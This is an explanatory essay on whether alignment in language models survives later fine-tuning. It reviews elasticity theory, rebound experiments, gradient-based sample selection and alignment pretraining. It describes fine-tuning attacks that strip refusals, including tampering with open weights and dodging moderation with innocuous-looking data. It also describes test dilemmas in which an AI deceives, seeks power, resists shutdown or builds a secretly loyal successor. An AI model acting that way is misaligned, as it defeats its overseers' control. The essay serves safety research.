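# Does robust alignment need more alignment data or a different loss landscape?

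## How alignment is trained into a language model, and how later training removes it

An aligned language model behaves as its developers intend. It helps with ordinary requests, refuses dangerous ones and does not deceive the people it works for. The model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights, which turns text into probabilities for what comes next. Developers first train it to predict text in general, then to follow examples of the behaviour they want. Others often train it further. A company may adapt a model to its own documents, and anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public. This later training can remove the intended behaviour, and this happens both accidentally and deliberately. In 2023 researchers undid a model's refusals by training it on as few as ten adversarial examples, a finding that *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) cites as evidence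 that alignment added late is shallow.

### The stages of training

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights, far fewer than a leading commercial model has. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, each model learned to predict 500 billion tokens of general web text (a token is a word or a piece of one). In midtraining, the next stage, each model trained on 50 billion more tokens: 25 billion from long documents, 24 billion from a higher-quality web collection and 1 billion from multiple-choice questions.

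Everything after that is post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce good answers to prompts. Tice and colleagues trained on 2.15 million conversations twice, for about 4 billion tokens. They then used direct preference optimisation, a form of preference tuning that takes a prompt with a better and a worse answer and adjusts the weights to make the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. Many developers add reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own answers and a grader scores them. Tice and colleagues left that stage out, though they took most of their post-training recipe from a project that includes it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents that project in full.

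Alignment data is any text meant to train a model to behave as intended, at any stage of training. Most of it is used in post-training, and refusals are only part of it. For each risky prompt in the safety data for NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the developers first infer whether the response should give helpline information, refuse with a brief explanation, or answer the harmless part of the request. A model then writes brief reasoning about the risk, followed by the response.

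*Alignment Pretraining* gives inconsistent figures for the amount of safety data in the example pipeline. The figure is 150,000 examples in the main text, but the three safety datasets listed in the appendix (10,957, 49,373 and 49,965 conversations) total 110,295, or 5.1% of conversations. The lower figure seems more accurate, because the rows of the appendix table add up to its printed total of 2,152,112, which makes an error in a single row unlikely. The number of preference pairs is also inconsistent, at 270,000 in the main text, 150,000 in the appendix and 259,922 in the table. By either count, safety examples made up 5 to 7% of a stage that accounted for less than 1% of all training tokens.

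### Whether alignment data is still small

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) base a well-known theory on that imbalance. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, they argue that models show elasticity, a tendency to return to the behaviour learned from the larger, earlier dataset. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) still assumes that pretraining corpora are vastly larger than alignment datasets. But post-training has grown a great deal, so this assumption is worth checking.

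The gap in compute between pretraining and post-training has narrowed. Ettinger and colleagues spent about 47 days on pretraining and midtraining for their largest model and about 9 days on post-training. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) puts reinforcement learning alone at 17% of the compute for one full pipeline, excluding the compute used to generate data offline, and predicts that the share will rise.

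Counting tokens gives a different result. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) breaks down the data for a Korean model with 688 billion weights. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which covers NVIDIA's largest model of that year, gives the number and length of the training sequences, which is enough to calculate the size of the fine-tuning stage.

| Pipeline | Tokens before post-training | Supervised fine-tuning tokens | Ratio | Safety examples in fine-tuning |
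|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | 550 billion | about 4 billion | 0.7% | 110,295 of 2.15 million (5.1%) |
| SK Telecom | 8.2 trillion | 60.6 billion | 0.7% | 82,860 of 9.05 million (0.9%) |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 20 trillion | about 70 billion | 0.35% | about 135,000 |

Fine-tuning sets have become much larger, but pretraining sets have grown as fast or faster, and most of the growth in fine-tuning data has gone to subjects other than safety. In A.X K2's fine-tuning data, mathematics and agent tasks (multi-step work with software tools) each supply about 28% of the tokens. Safety supplies 0.14%, or 80 million tokens, which is roughly one for every hundred thousand tokens of pretraining.

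Safety makes up 0.9% of A.X K2's examples but only 0.14% of its tokens, because safety answers are short and worked mathematics is long. Which figure matters depends on how training averages the loss. *Nemotron 3 Super* first averaged it over all output tokens, which lets long answers dominate, and then over conversations, which gives a short refusal the same weight as a long proof.

Alignment data is hard to count for two reasons. First, developers now put assistant-style text into pretraining. SK Telecom's planned mixtures, multiplied by the length of each stage, imply about 570 billion tokens of instruction-style data before post-training starts, or 7% of the total and more than nine times the fine-tuning set. The stated purpose of this data is following instructions and doing tasks well, with no mention of safety, but if all such text counts as alignment data, alignment data is no longer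 tiny. Second, in reinforcement learning the model writes the text and the signal comes from the grader's score, so token counts are a poor measure of its influence. *Nemotron 3 Super* trained on 21 reinforcement-learning environments and added two for safety, one against needless refusals and one against attempts to talk the model out of its rules. The premise that alignment data is tiny holds easily for safety data alone, but it is now doubtful for assistant training as a whole.

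### Loss, gradient, curvature and Fisher information

Training lowers a number called the loss. For text prediction, the loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the text that actually came next. Ji and colleagues write the losses for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning in the same form; only the data differ. The loss landscape is this number viewed as a surface over all possible settings of the weights. The gradient is the slope of the surface at the current setting, and a gradient step moves the weights a little way downhill:

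$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the size of the step.

Take a model with only two weights, $a$ and $b$, that either refuses or answers one kind of harmful request. Let its probability of refusing be

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = 10a + b.$$

At $a = 0.2$ and $b = 1$, $z$ is 3 and the model refuses 95.3% of the time. The alignment loss is $-\log p$, and its gradient is $-(1-p)\,(10,\,1)$, or about $(-0.47,\,-0.05)$. One step with $\eta = 0.1$ raises $a$ by 0.047 and $b$ by 0.005, and the refusal rate rises to 97.0%.

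Curvature, or sharpness, is how fast the slope of the loss changes as the weights move in a given direction. At the starting point, it is 4.5 along $a$ and 0.045 along $b$. Lowering $a$ by 0.1 reduces refusals from 95.3% to 88.1%, while lowering $b$ by the same amount reduces them only to 94.8%.

The Fisher information matrix measures how strongly small weight changes alter the model's output probabilities, whatever the right answer may be. For this model it is

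$$F = p(1-p)\begin{pmatrix}100 & 10\\ 10 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

A small change $\delta$ in the weights shifts the output distribution by a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ) of about $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\top}F\delta$. In this example, $F$ equals the matrix of curvatures. In a large network the two generally differ, and they are closest where the model's predictions match the data. The off-diagonal entries of $F$ also matter, because changes to two weights can cancel. Raising $a$ by 0.1 while lowering $b$ by 1 leaves $z$ at 3, so the weights can move any distance along that line without changing the model's refusals.

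Now suppose that someone trains the model on arithmetic. The alignment data is no longer part of the training, so the arithmetic loss does not measure refusals, and the earlier data can protect them only through where it left the weights. If the arithmetic gradient happens to run along the harmless line, the first step does not weaken refusals. But the arithmetic loss is curved too, so its gradient changes direction as the weights move, and *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) attributes the erosion of safety to that change.

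More alignment training moves the model to a flatter region of the loss landscape. When $z$ reaches 6, the model refuses 99.8% of the time, and the factor $p(1-p)$ has dropped from 0.045 to 0.0025. Lowering $a$ by 0.1 now reduces the refusal rate by less than half a percentage point, compared with seven before.

That flatness does not protect against training on compliant answers. The loss for complying is $-\log(1-p)$ and its gradient is $p\,(10,\,1)$, which is largest where the model refuses most reliably. One step with $\eta = 0.1$ takes refusals from 99.8% to below 2%. A two-weight model exaggerates the speed, but the asymmetry is general for this type of loss, because examples that contradict a confident prediction produce larger gradients than examples that agree with it. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* starts from a related hypothesis, that the high-gradient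 examples in a fine-tuning set speed up the drift away from aligned behaviour.

### Kinds of later training

The content of the later training data matters a good deal. Benign fine-tuning uses harmless material, such as mathematics problems, with no intent to weaken safety. Narrowly harmful fine-tuning uses bad examples from one area, but it can make a model behave badly far outside that area, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Openly harmful fine-tuning pairs dangerous requests with compliant answers.

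*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) classifies tampering by intent. It is accidental when a developer adapts a model for a legitimate purpose and weakens its safeguards in the process, and malicious when the aim is to remove them. The training data is not enough to tell the two apart. An attacker may choose innocuous-looking examples to get past a provider's moderation, and Tice and colleagues cite work that found emergent misalignment in realistic post-training, where presumably nobody wanted it.

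Accidental removal of alignment is easier to prevent than deliberate removal, because the developer doing the fine-tuning would probably accept help, such as a few safety examples mixed into the new data. A safeguard against deliberate removal has to withstand someone who can try many training settings and keep the one that works. Hossain and colleagues note that when a model's weights are public, only defences built in before release can be relied on to be present, since nobody supervises what happens afterwards. They count tampering as successful only if the model complies with more unsafe requests and keeps most of its general ability, because a model too damaged to be useful is worth little to an attacker.

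Weights can also change without training. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) lists quantisation (rounding the weights to save memory), random noise and hardware faults among the changes that may degrade safety. These are not erasure in the sense used here, but a safeguard in a sharp region of the loss landscape would be vulnerable to them too.

### The proposal and its two branches

According to one proposal, alignment will resist erasure by later training only if developers use extensive alignment data or change the loss landscape to make the alignment hard to remove.

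Under this claim, robust alignment requires extensive alignment data, a changed loss landscape, or both, but neither is guaranteed to work. If further training quickly removes the alignment learned from a large dataset, or if a landscape method fails, the claim can still be true. A counterexample would be a model whose alignment survives further training although it had neither extensive data nor a changed landscape.

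"Extensive" alignment can refer to the number of alignment examples, their proportion of the training data, or how early they appear in training. *LoX* (2025) aligned models on different numbers of examples, then fine-tuned them on school mathematics. The attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers, was 33% after alignment on 22,500 examples and 15% after 65,600. Developers can also raise the proportion of alignment data without adding examples, by cutting other data. Ji and colleagues suggest cleaning the pretraining data, though they don't consider it cost-effective. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) moves safety training into midtraining and then tests whether it survives fine-tuning on 9,000 examples with no safety content. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) starts at the first token, with inserted reflections that make up only about 0.55% of the training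 mixture.

The data also differed in content. Tice and colleagues added documents about AI systems that resist the temptation to deceive or seize power, while their post-training safety data dealt mainly with toxic and dangerous requests. The added documents made up about 1% of pretraining and midtraining, or 5.5 billion tokens, which is more than the entire supervised fine-tuning stage. The benefit persisted through post-training, but their main comparison changed volume, timing and content together, so it can't separate their effects.

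The landscape branch is at least as loosely defined. It can mean steering training towards flatter minima, where small weight changes barely raise the loss. SK Telecom averages the last six checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) of pretraining partly because the averaged weights tend to lie in a flatter region, though its aim is general performance. *Aligned but Fragile* changes the optimiser, the rule that turns the loss into weight updates. Developers can also simulate fine-tuning attacks during training and favour weights that withstand them. Or they can reparameterise the finished model, altering its weights so that it gives the same outputs but responds differently to further training. Only some reparameterisation methods, such as those that insert extra layers, change the network's architecture, so evidence for the landscape branch is not necessarily evidence for new architectures.

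The second branch, a different loss landscape, is hard to separate from the first. In the two-weight model, more alignment training came with a flatter landscape, and any training that changes the weights also changes the landscape around them. A more serious problem is that "so that training cannot easily remove the alignment" nearly restates what it means to resist erasure. Read that way, every robust model satisfies the branch by definition, and no experiment could count against it. To make the branch testable, someone has to measure a property of the landscape, such as curvature, before the later training begins and use it to predict how much training the alignment will survive.

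## The elasticity result: small alignment datasets are undone first

The idea that robust alignment needs more data draws on a theory by Ji and colleagues, who argue that further training erodes what a model learned from a small dataset faster than what it learned from a large one. They released the paper in 2024, and it won a best paper award at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

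Their central term, inverse alignment, means returning an aligned model to within a small distance of its earlier behaviour by training it on far less data than the alignment took. A model is elastic if some simple procedure can do this. The definition doesn't specify how to measure the distance. The theory uses compression and most of the experiments use scores for sentiment or safety, so a result about one measure may not carry over to the other.

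### Training as compression

A model that predicts text can also compress it. A suitable code stores each token in $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the model gave that token. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and a token with probability 1/8 takes three. The average number of bits per token is the training loss in different units, so lowering the loss is the same as shortening the compressed file. Ji and colleagues therefore use compressed length to measure how well a model has learned a dataset.

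To calculate that length, Ji and colleagues treat every token as 0 or 1, which turns a dataset into a binary tree. Each response is a path from the root to a leaf. The leaf carries the response's probability, and every node above it carries the sum of the probabilities directly below. If half of a dataset's responses are "0", a quarter are "10" and a quarter are "11", Huffman coding, a standard method that gives common items short codes, assigns them one, two and two bits, for an average of 1.5. A real model cannot store a tree of unlimited depth, so they assume that it captures only the top layers and that larger models reach deeper.

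The size of each dataset matters when a model learns several of them. Ji and colleagues treat this as building one code for the combined data, with each dataset weighted by its size:

$$p^{D} = \frac{\sum_i |D_i|\,p^{D_i}}{\sum_i |D_i|}$$

If one dataset is 125 times as large as another, it supplies 99.2% of the mixture, and the shared code suits it far better. A dataset's compression rate is its encoded length under this code divided by its original length. The normalised rate, $\gamma$, is the compression rate minus the logarithm of the number of leaves in the dataset's tree, which makes datasets with different trees comparable. A lower $\gamma$ means better compression.

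### The theorem and the ratio k

The theorem has three datasets: $D_1$ for pretraining, $D_2$ for alignment and $D_3$ for whatever training comes later. Two ratios describe their sizes, $k = |D_1|/|D_2|$, which is large, and $l = |D_3|/|D_2|$, which is small. In the final version, the result is

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(-k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad \frac{d\gamma_1}{dl} < 0, \qquad \frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} > 0.$$

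The symbol $\Theta$ means that the two sides match up to a constant factor. As the later dataset grows, the model compresses the pretraining data slightly better and the alignment data worse, with the alignment change about $k$ times as fast. In an earlier version, both compression rates rose, meaning the model got worse at compressing both datasets. The signs in the final version are much more consistent with a return to pretraining.

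Tice and colleagues used 500 billion tokens for pretraining and about 4 billion for supervised fine-tuning, which gives $k = 125$. A later dataset that changes the pretraining rate by one unit would therefore change the alignment rate by about 125 units. Lowering $k$ to 10 would take 50 billion alignment tokens, more than twelve times as many as they used. If we count only safety data, $k$ for SK Telecom's model is about 100,000, and lowering it to 10 would take 820 billion safety tokens.

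Ji and colleagues compare the two datasets to springs joined end to end. A pull on the pair exerts the same force on each spring, and the softer one stretches further. Dataset size plays the part of stiffness, and the stretch is the change in the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's output and that dataset:

$$F \propto |D_i|\,\Delta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

The spring analogy fits the earlier version of the theorem better than the final one. Springs in series both lengthen when pulled, but in the final theorem one rate falls while the other rises, and the formula works only because Ji and colleagues take absolute values. A stretched spring also returns by itself once released, while a model's weights change only if someone trains it.

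### Where the factor of k comes from

A short calculation gives the factor of $k$ without most of the paper's assumptions. Let $m = (kp_1 + p_2)/(k+1)$ be the mixture of pretraining and alignment data, and let the new data take up a small share $w$ of the total. The mixture then changes by $w(p_3 - m)$. Dataset $i$ has a code length of $-\sum p_i \log m$, so its length changes by

$$\Delta\gamma_i = w\left(1 - \sum \frac{p_i\,p_3}{m}\right).$$

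Multiplying the pretraining change by $k$ and adding the alignment change gives zero, because $kp_1 + p_2$ equals $(k+1)m$ and the probabilities in $p_3$ sum to one. So $\Delta\gamma_2 = -k\,\Delta\gamma_1$. This holds for any small new dataset, as long as the old mixture gave some probability to everything in it. That mixture is already the best code for the old data as a whole, so a small change leaves the total length of that data the same. If one dataset's total length increases, the other's decreases by the same amount, and the change per token is larger for the smaller dataset because it has fewer tokens.

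Which dataset's compression gets worse depends on the new data and isn't determined by the equation alone. If the new data resembles pretraining text, compression of the alignment data gets worse, as the theorem states. If it resembles alignment text, compression of the alignment data improves $k$ times as fast as compression of the pretraining data worsens, so small datasets are more sensitive in both directions.

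The proof assumes neither kind of resemblance. Ji and colleagues treat the response probabilities in the three datasets as independent draws from the same Pareto distribution, which is heavy-tailed. Under that assumption, the signs are the opposite of the published ones. This is easy to check with a simpler distribution. If each response has a relative weight of 1 or 3 with equal chance, independently in each dataset, and $k$ is 10, then the sum in the formula above is 0.978 for the pretraining data and 1.223 for the alignment data. Compression of the pretraining data gets slightly worse, and compression of the alignment data improves by ten times as much. The Pareto distribution gives the same signs. The published proof gets the opposite signs because it drops one term of order $1/k^2$ but keeps another of the same order.

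Because of the error, the theorem as stated gives no reason to expect unrelated training to return a model to its pretrained behaviour, though models may still be elastic. Such a return would require later data that looks more like pretraining text than like alignment text. Much ordinary fine-tuning data might meet that condition, but someone would have to measure it.

A second difficulty is that a joint code doesn't depend on the order of the training data. In the theorem, 2,000 harmful examples have the same influence whether they come first or last. In practice they come last, when the model is no longer being trained on the earlier data, and in the two-weight model a single training step reversed nearly all refusals. Alignment data raises the same problem. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples changes a model's behaviour a great deal, but in a joint code with trillions of tokens of web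 text, those examples would have little influence unless their prompts were unlike anything on the web.

### Resistance: training backwards and forwards

Because the theorem does not settle the direction, the claim rests mainly on experiments. The first tests for what Ji and colleagues call resistance, the tendency of a pretrained model to keep its original behaviour when someone tries to align it. They fine-tuned three pretrained Llama models, with 7 to 13 billion weights, each on one of three datasets covering general instructions, truthful answers and safe answers. They saved a copy of the model after each third of the data.

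Each saved copy then wrote answers to held-out prompts. Ji and colleagues trained an earlier copy on a later copy's answers (forward alignment) and the later copy on the earlier copy's answers (inverse alignment). For the first and second copies of Llama2-7B, the loss on general instructions was 0.2018 for forward alignment and 0.1589 for inverse alignment. On the safety data, the losses were 0.2809 and 0.2730, respectively. Inverse alignment had the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, though some gaps were tiny, the smallest being 0.1721 against 0.1719.

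These pairs of losses are hard to compare because they come from different texts. Even a perfect model of a text has some loss, equal to the text's unpredictability, or entropy. If the earlier copy writes more predictable answers than the later one, training on the earlier copy's answers will end at a lower loss even if both directions are equally easy. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero for a perfect model of any text, and Ji and colleagues report it for a finer set of copies of Llama2-7B. It was 0.4568 forward and 0.2796 backward for the first two copies, and 0.3778 forward and 0.2752 backward for the second and third. This answers much of the objection for one model, but the two directions still lack a common scale because the divergence is not symmetric and each direction uses a different target.

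Even a clean asymmetry would leave the cause uncertain. The later copy has already passed through the earlier copy's state, and that alone might make it easier to return there than to move the earlier copy to a state it has never been in, whatever the sizes of the datasets. Comparing models with the same fine-tuning but different amounts of pretraining would help separate the two explanations, but Ji and colleagues vary pretraining only in their other experiment.

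### Rebound: more alignment data and a larger fall

That experiment concerns rebound, the weakening of an aligned model's trained behaviour when it trains on opposing data. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 positive examples and then on between 100 and 2,000 negative ones. The positive and negative examples were favourable and unfavourable film reviews in one task, and safe and unsafe answers in the other. Separate models scored the results.

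Models trained on more positive data scored better at first but worse after the negative training. The same thing happened on the review task when Ji and colleagues replaced the second stage of supervised training with each of four preference-based or reinforcement-learning methods, including direct preference optimisation. When the order was reversed, models with more negative training became more positive after training on positive reviews, so the effect is not limited to good behaviour.

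Ji and colleagues also measured how far each safety-trained model had diverged from its pretrained version, then counted the unsafe examples needed to bring that divergence below 0.01.

| Safe examples | Llama2-7B: divergence after alignment | Llama2-7B: unsafe examples to return | Gemma-2B: divergence after alignment | Gemma-2B: unsafe examples to return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.21 | 961 | 0.18 | 923 |
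| 2,000 | 0.22 | 844 | 0.21 | 853 |
| 5,000 | 0.26 | 801 | 0.24 | 709 |
| 10,000 | 0.27 | 729 | 0.25 | 598 |

The models that training on safe examples had changed most needed the fewest unsafe examples to revert. After training on 10,000 safe examples, Llama2-7B reverted with about 7% as much unsafe data, which fits the definition of inverse alignment. After 1,000 safe examples, it needed 961 unsafe ones, which is not "far less" data, as the definition requires.

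Rebound also grew with model size and the amount of pretraining. Ji and colleagues tested the review task on Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights, and on copies of TinyLlama, a small open model, saved after 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 trillion tokens. Scores for the larger or longer-trained models dropped faster at first and then levelled off. An earlier copy of TinyLlama, saved after 0.1 trillion tokens, showed almost no effect, but one saved after 0.5 trillion showed it clearly, and Ji and colleagues infer a threshold between the two.

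The TinyLlama comparison is the closest Ji and colleagues come to testing $k$, since it changes the amount of pretraining and holds the alignment data fixed. But larger models and models with more pretraining usually learn new tasks from fewer examples, so they would pick up the negative style faster even with no tendency to return to their pretrained behaviour. The levelling-off is also ambiguous. Ji and colleagues interpret the steep part of the curve as a return to pretraining and the flat part as the harder process of moving beyond it, but most learning curves have this shape.

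Scale also matters here. Tice and colleagues looked for elasticity in their 6.9-billion-parameter model and did not find it, even though they fine-tuned it on much more data than any of these experiments used.

### Whether theory and experiment agree

The rebound result contradicts the theory that Ji and colleagues offer for it. In a joint code, adding alignment data always shortens the code for alignment text, whatever else is in the mixture. A model aligned on 10,000 examples should therefore remain better aligned than one aligned on 1,000 after the same negative training, but in the experiment it became less aligned. A simple pull back to pretraining would not produce this either. It could bring both models to the same level of alignment, but it would not make the one that started out better aligned end up worse.

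Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer an account that may explain the crossing. They follow the probability $S$ that a model gives an aligned answer and derive how one small step of supervised fine-tuning changes it. In the simplest case, where each training example affects only predictions like itself, the change at one token has the form

$$\Delta S \propto \pi^+\pi^-\,(F_{\text{rebound}} + F_{\text{drive}}),$$

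$$F_{\text{rebound}} = -\pi^+\sum_i (q^+_i)^2 + \pi^-\sum_i (q^-_i)^2, \qquad F_{\text{drive}} = \sum_i (q^+_i - q^-_i)\,p_i.$$

Here $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ are the model's current chances of giving an aligned and an unaligned answer. The distribution of the next token is $q^+$ in answers that turn out aligned and $q^-$ in answers that turn out unaligned. The new training data enters only through $p$, in the driving force. The force raises $S$ if that data looks like the model's aligned answers and lowers it if the data looks like the unaligned ones.

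The rebound force depends on the model alone. Fine-tuning lowers the probability of whatever the model now predicts and raises the probability of what the data contains. If a model concentrates its aligned answers on a few openings, fine-tuning therefore lowers the probability of those openings more. The sum of squares measures this concentration. It is 1 if every aligned answer starts with the same token and 0.1 if the answers are spread evenly over ten. Suppose a model gives an aligned answer 90% of the time and spreads its unaligned answers evenly over ten openings. If its aligned answers are also spread evenly over ten openings, the rebound force is $-0.09 + 0.01 = -0.08$. If they all use one, it is $-0.9 + 0.01 = -0.89$, about eleven times as strong.

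These formulas don't include pretraining data. The push comes from the model's current answers and can go in either direction, so a strongly misaligned model is pushed towards alignment. This fits the reversed experiment on film reviews without relying on the size of the pretraining set.

A high level of alignment alone does not explain the crossing. Suppose two models are equally narrow and differ only in $\pi^+$, with one giving aligned answers 90% of the time and the other 70%. Under this simplified equation, the more aligned model falls more slowly at first because its factor $\pi^+\pi^-$ is smaller. It speeds up later, but its alignment never drops below the other's, since two such models at the same level of alignment would change at the same rate. For the curves to cross, the models must also differ in some other way, possibly in narrowness. A model trained on 10,000 examples in one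 style has probably settled on fewer openings than one trained on 1,000. Ji and colleagues varied the number of examples but did not measure the variety of the answers, so this is a guess about their models. Huang and colleagues did vary the diversity of fine-tuning data in safety experiments, and the rebound changed as their formula predicts.

On this account, adding more alignment data can make a model either more or less robust. Varied examples would spread the aligned answers out and weaken the rebound, while more examples of the same kind might strengthen it. The effect also depends on the later training. *LoX* found that more alignment data protected a model against later training on school mathematics, which barely conflicts with refusals. Ji and colleagues trained on the opposite of the aligned behaviour. Both results can be true if extra data helps against unrelated training but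 not against opposing training, though the two studies also differ in models, alignment methods and amounts of data.

Huang and colleagues aligned models, weakened the alignment with later fine-tuning and then aligned them again. The second alignment went substantially faster than the first in tests on safety, emergent misalignment and sentiment. If the fine-tuning had returned the models to their pretrained state, the second alignment should have taken about as long as the first. Some trace of the first alignment survived even though the models' answers no longer showed it, so testing answers alone can overstate how much alignment a model has lost.

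Their derivation also has a weak point, which is its assumption that training on one example affects predictions on another in roughly the same way throughout fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues support this with evidence from short fine-tuning runs on base models, which are more like the rebound experiments than like months of commercial post-training.

### Which training examples do the damage

Ji and colleagues consider only the total size of the later dataset. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, from April 2026, extends the idea to individual examples. It hypothesizes that a large gradient on an example indicates that alignment moved the model away from its pretrained behavior there, so training on that example reverses the change.

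The experiment used two aligned models, Qwen-2.5-7B and LLaMA-3.1-8B, and a collection of 15,000 harmless instructions and answers. The researchers ranked the examples by the size of their gradient in the aligned model. They then fine-tuned separate copies on 3,000 examples taken from the top of the ranking, from the middle or at random. The first number in each cell below is the attack success rate, and the other two are divergences from the pretrained and aligned models.

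| Examples used | Qwen-2.5-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (aligned model) | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Middle of the ranking | 5.8%; 0.18 and 0.17 | 4.9%; 0.68 and 0.06 |
| Random | 12.7%; 0.15 and 0.23 | 9.8%; 0.55 and 0.11 |
| Largest gradients | 18.4%; 0.14 and 0.25 | 15.1%; 0.51 and 0.14 |

Within each column, every run used the same pretraining data, alignment data and number of new examples. The attack success rate still varied about threefold, so the ratio of dataset sizes leaves much of the damage unexplained.

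Models trained on large-gradient examples ended nearer to the pretrained model and further from the aligned one, which is the direction elasticity predicts. But LLaMA was still much closer to the aligned model (a divergence of 0.14) than to the pretrained model (0.51), even though its attack success rate had risen almost fivefold. A model can therefore lose many of its refusals while still behaving mostly like the aligned version.

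The evidence on gradient direction is weaker. If large-gradient examples reverse alignment, their gradients should point from the aligned weights back towards the pretrained ones. The researchers compared directions using only the 1,000 weights that alignment had changed most in each part of the network. In some parts of the final layer, large gradients pointed back slightly more than medium ones. In one part of Qwen's final layer, the average similarity was 0.119 for large gradients and 0.104 for medium ones, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlations between similarity and gradient size ranged from 0.18 to 0.41, and the middle layers showed no effect. Experiments that vary both the alignment data and the optimisation have also produced evidence against gradient conflict as the explanation.

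Large-gradient examples are also mostly short-answer tasks, such as classification, where the training data contains a word or two but the aligned model would write a paragraph. This difference in format makes the gradient large, and the example may have nothing to do with safety. Training on such short answers could weaken refusals simply by changing how the model begins a reply, which would agree with Huang and colleagues' finding that alignment depends mostly on early tokens.

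A simpler possibility is that large gradients move the weights further. To test this, the researchers capped the size of the gradient during a longer run on four tasks in sequence. Qwen's average attack success rate fell only from 36.7% to 31.2%, while choosing medium-gradient examples brought it down to 10.2%. They conclude that gradient size alone is not the problem and that the choice of examples matters. The test is weaker than it looks. They used AdamW, an optimiser that already rescales each update by the recent size of the gradients, so capping the gradients does little to shorten the steps.

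The method is still useful for a developer who wants to keep a model safe during harmless fine-tuning. A random fifth of the data gave an average attack success rate of 31.1% in the same sequence, three times the rate for the medium-gradient fifth. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients reduced the rate slightly further, to 8.4%, but lowered task performance by 0.8 points. The selection adds 51% to the computation. The method doesn't protect against someone who wants to remove the safeguards, because that person chooses the fine-tuning examples.

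### From the elasticity result to the two-branch proposal

Ji and colleagues make fairly modest recommendations. They suggest cleaning the pretraining data so that the model's final behaviour is easier to shape, and they call for alignment algorithms whose effects on the weights go deeper than surface behaviour. They also suggest using similar amounts of data for different alignment goals, so that later training does not weaken the goal with the least data. Their theorem could in principle help a developer calculate those amounts, but it requires separate, independent datasets, and real datasets overlap.

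The claim that only extensive alignment data or a changed loss landscape will make alignment last is an inference from this result, and Ji and colleagues do not state it. The reasoning would be that if the imbalance between datasets causes erasure, developers can either reduce the imbalance with extensive alignment data or keep it from causing erasure, for example by changing the loss landscape.

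The theorem gives more support to adding alignment data than to changing the loss landscape. It includes dataset size, so it at least describes what more alignment data would change, but it does not include the model's weights, gradients or curvature. Changing the landscape comes up only as the remaining option if the data cannot grow enough, and support for it has to come from other work.

The evidence for extensive data is also indirect, because no experiment by Ji and colleagues comes near the amounts needed. Their largest alignment set in the rebound tests had 10,000 examples, compared with trillions of tokens of pretraining. Within that range, multiplying the alignment data by ten made rebound worse, but $k$ stayed enormous throughout. Experiments that put alignment data into pretraining are needed to test whether the trend reverses when that data makes up a tenth, or even a hundredth,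 of everything the model sees.

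## Adding documents about well-behaved AI to pretraining

Ji and colleagues mostly varied what happens after pretraining, whereas in January 2026 Tice and colleagues varied the pretraining itself. They trained models from scratch on different text about AI, gave them all the same post-training and compared how they behaved. The web has many descriptions of AI systems that deceive people or seize power, in both science fiction and safety research. Tice and colleagues worried that a model trained on such text might learn to predict that an AI assistant will act that way, and then act that way itself. They call this self-fulfilling misalignment. They call curating pretraining data to reduce this risk, mainly by adding text about AI that behaves well, alignment pretraining.

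### Four models and 4,174 dilemmas

The main test has 4,174 questions, each describing a scenario with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model must design its successor and can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The misaligned action usually brings something useful for almost any goal, such as resources or protection from shutdown. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, wrote the questions from blog posts, podcast transcripts and textbook chapters on AI safety. Tice and colleagues put each question to the models in eight formats, covering both orders of the answers, and report how often the models chose the misaligned action.

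For each of the 2,671 questions drawn from articles, other language models wrote thousands of documents, such as news reports, lectures and research papers. In the aligned documents, an AI faces a similar choice and takes the aligned action, with an explanation of why it avoided the other one, while in the misaligned documents it does the opposite. The remaining 1,503 questions, drawn from a textbook, had no matching documents, so they test whether a model has learned more than the answers to particular questions.

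Of the four main models, one was trained on ordinary web text and one on text filtered with a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus documents about AI, which made up about 1% of the total and showed misaligned AI for one model and aligned AI for the other. Before post-training, the model given documents about aligned AI chose the misaligned action on 9% of the article questions, compared with 45% for the model trained only on ordinary text. On the textbook questions, the figures were 6% and 40%, so the effect carried over to scenarios that the added documents didn't cover.

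The 45% is close to the 50% that random choice would give. The ordinary model also had the strongest preference for one answer position, and averaging over both orders pulls such a model's score towards 50%. The aligned documents may therefore have given the model a preference where it had hardly any, rather than overcome a bad one.

All the models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation. The table gives each model's share of misaligned choices on the article questions, and it includes four extra models that received their documents late. The last column shows the results with an added instruction telling the model that it is a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

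| Added documents | Before post-training | After post-training | After, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| None, AI discussion removed | 30.9% | 30.8% | 27.7% |
| Aligned, throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
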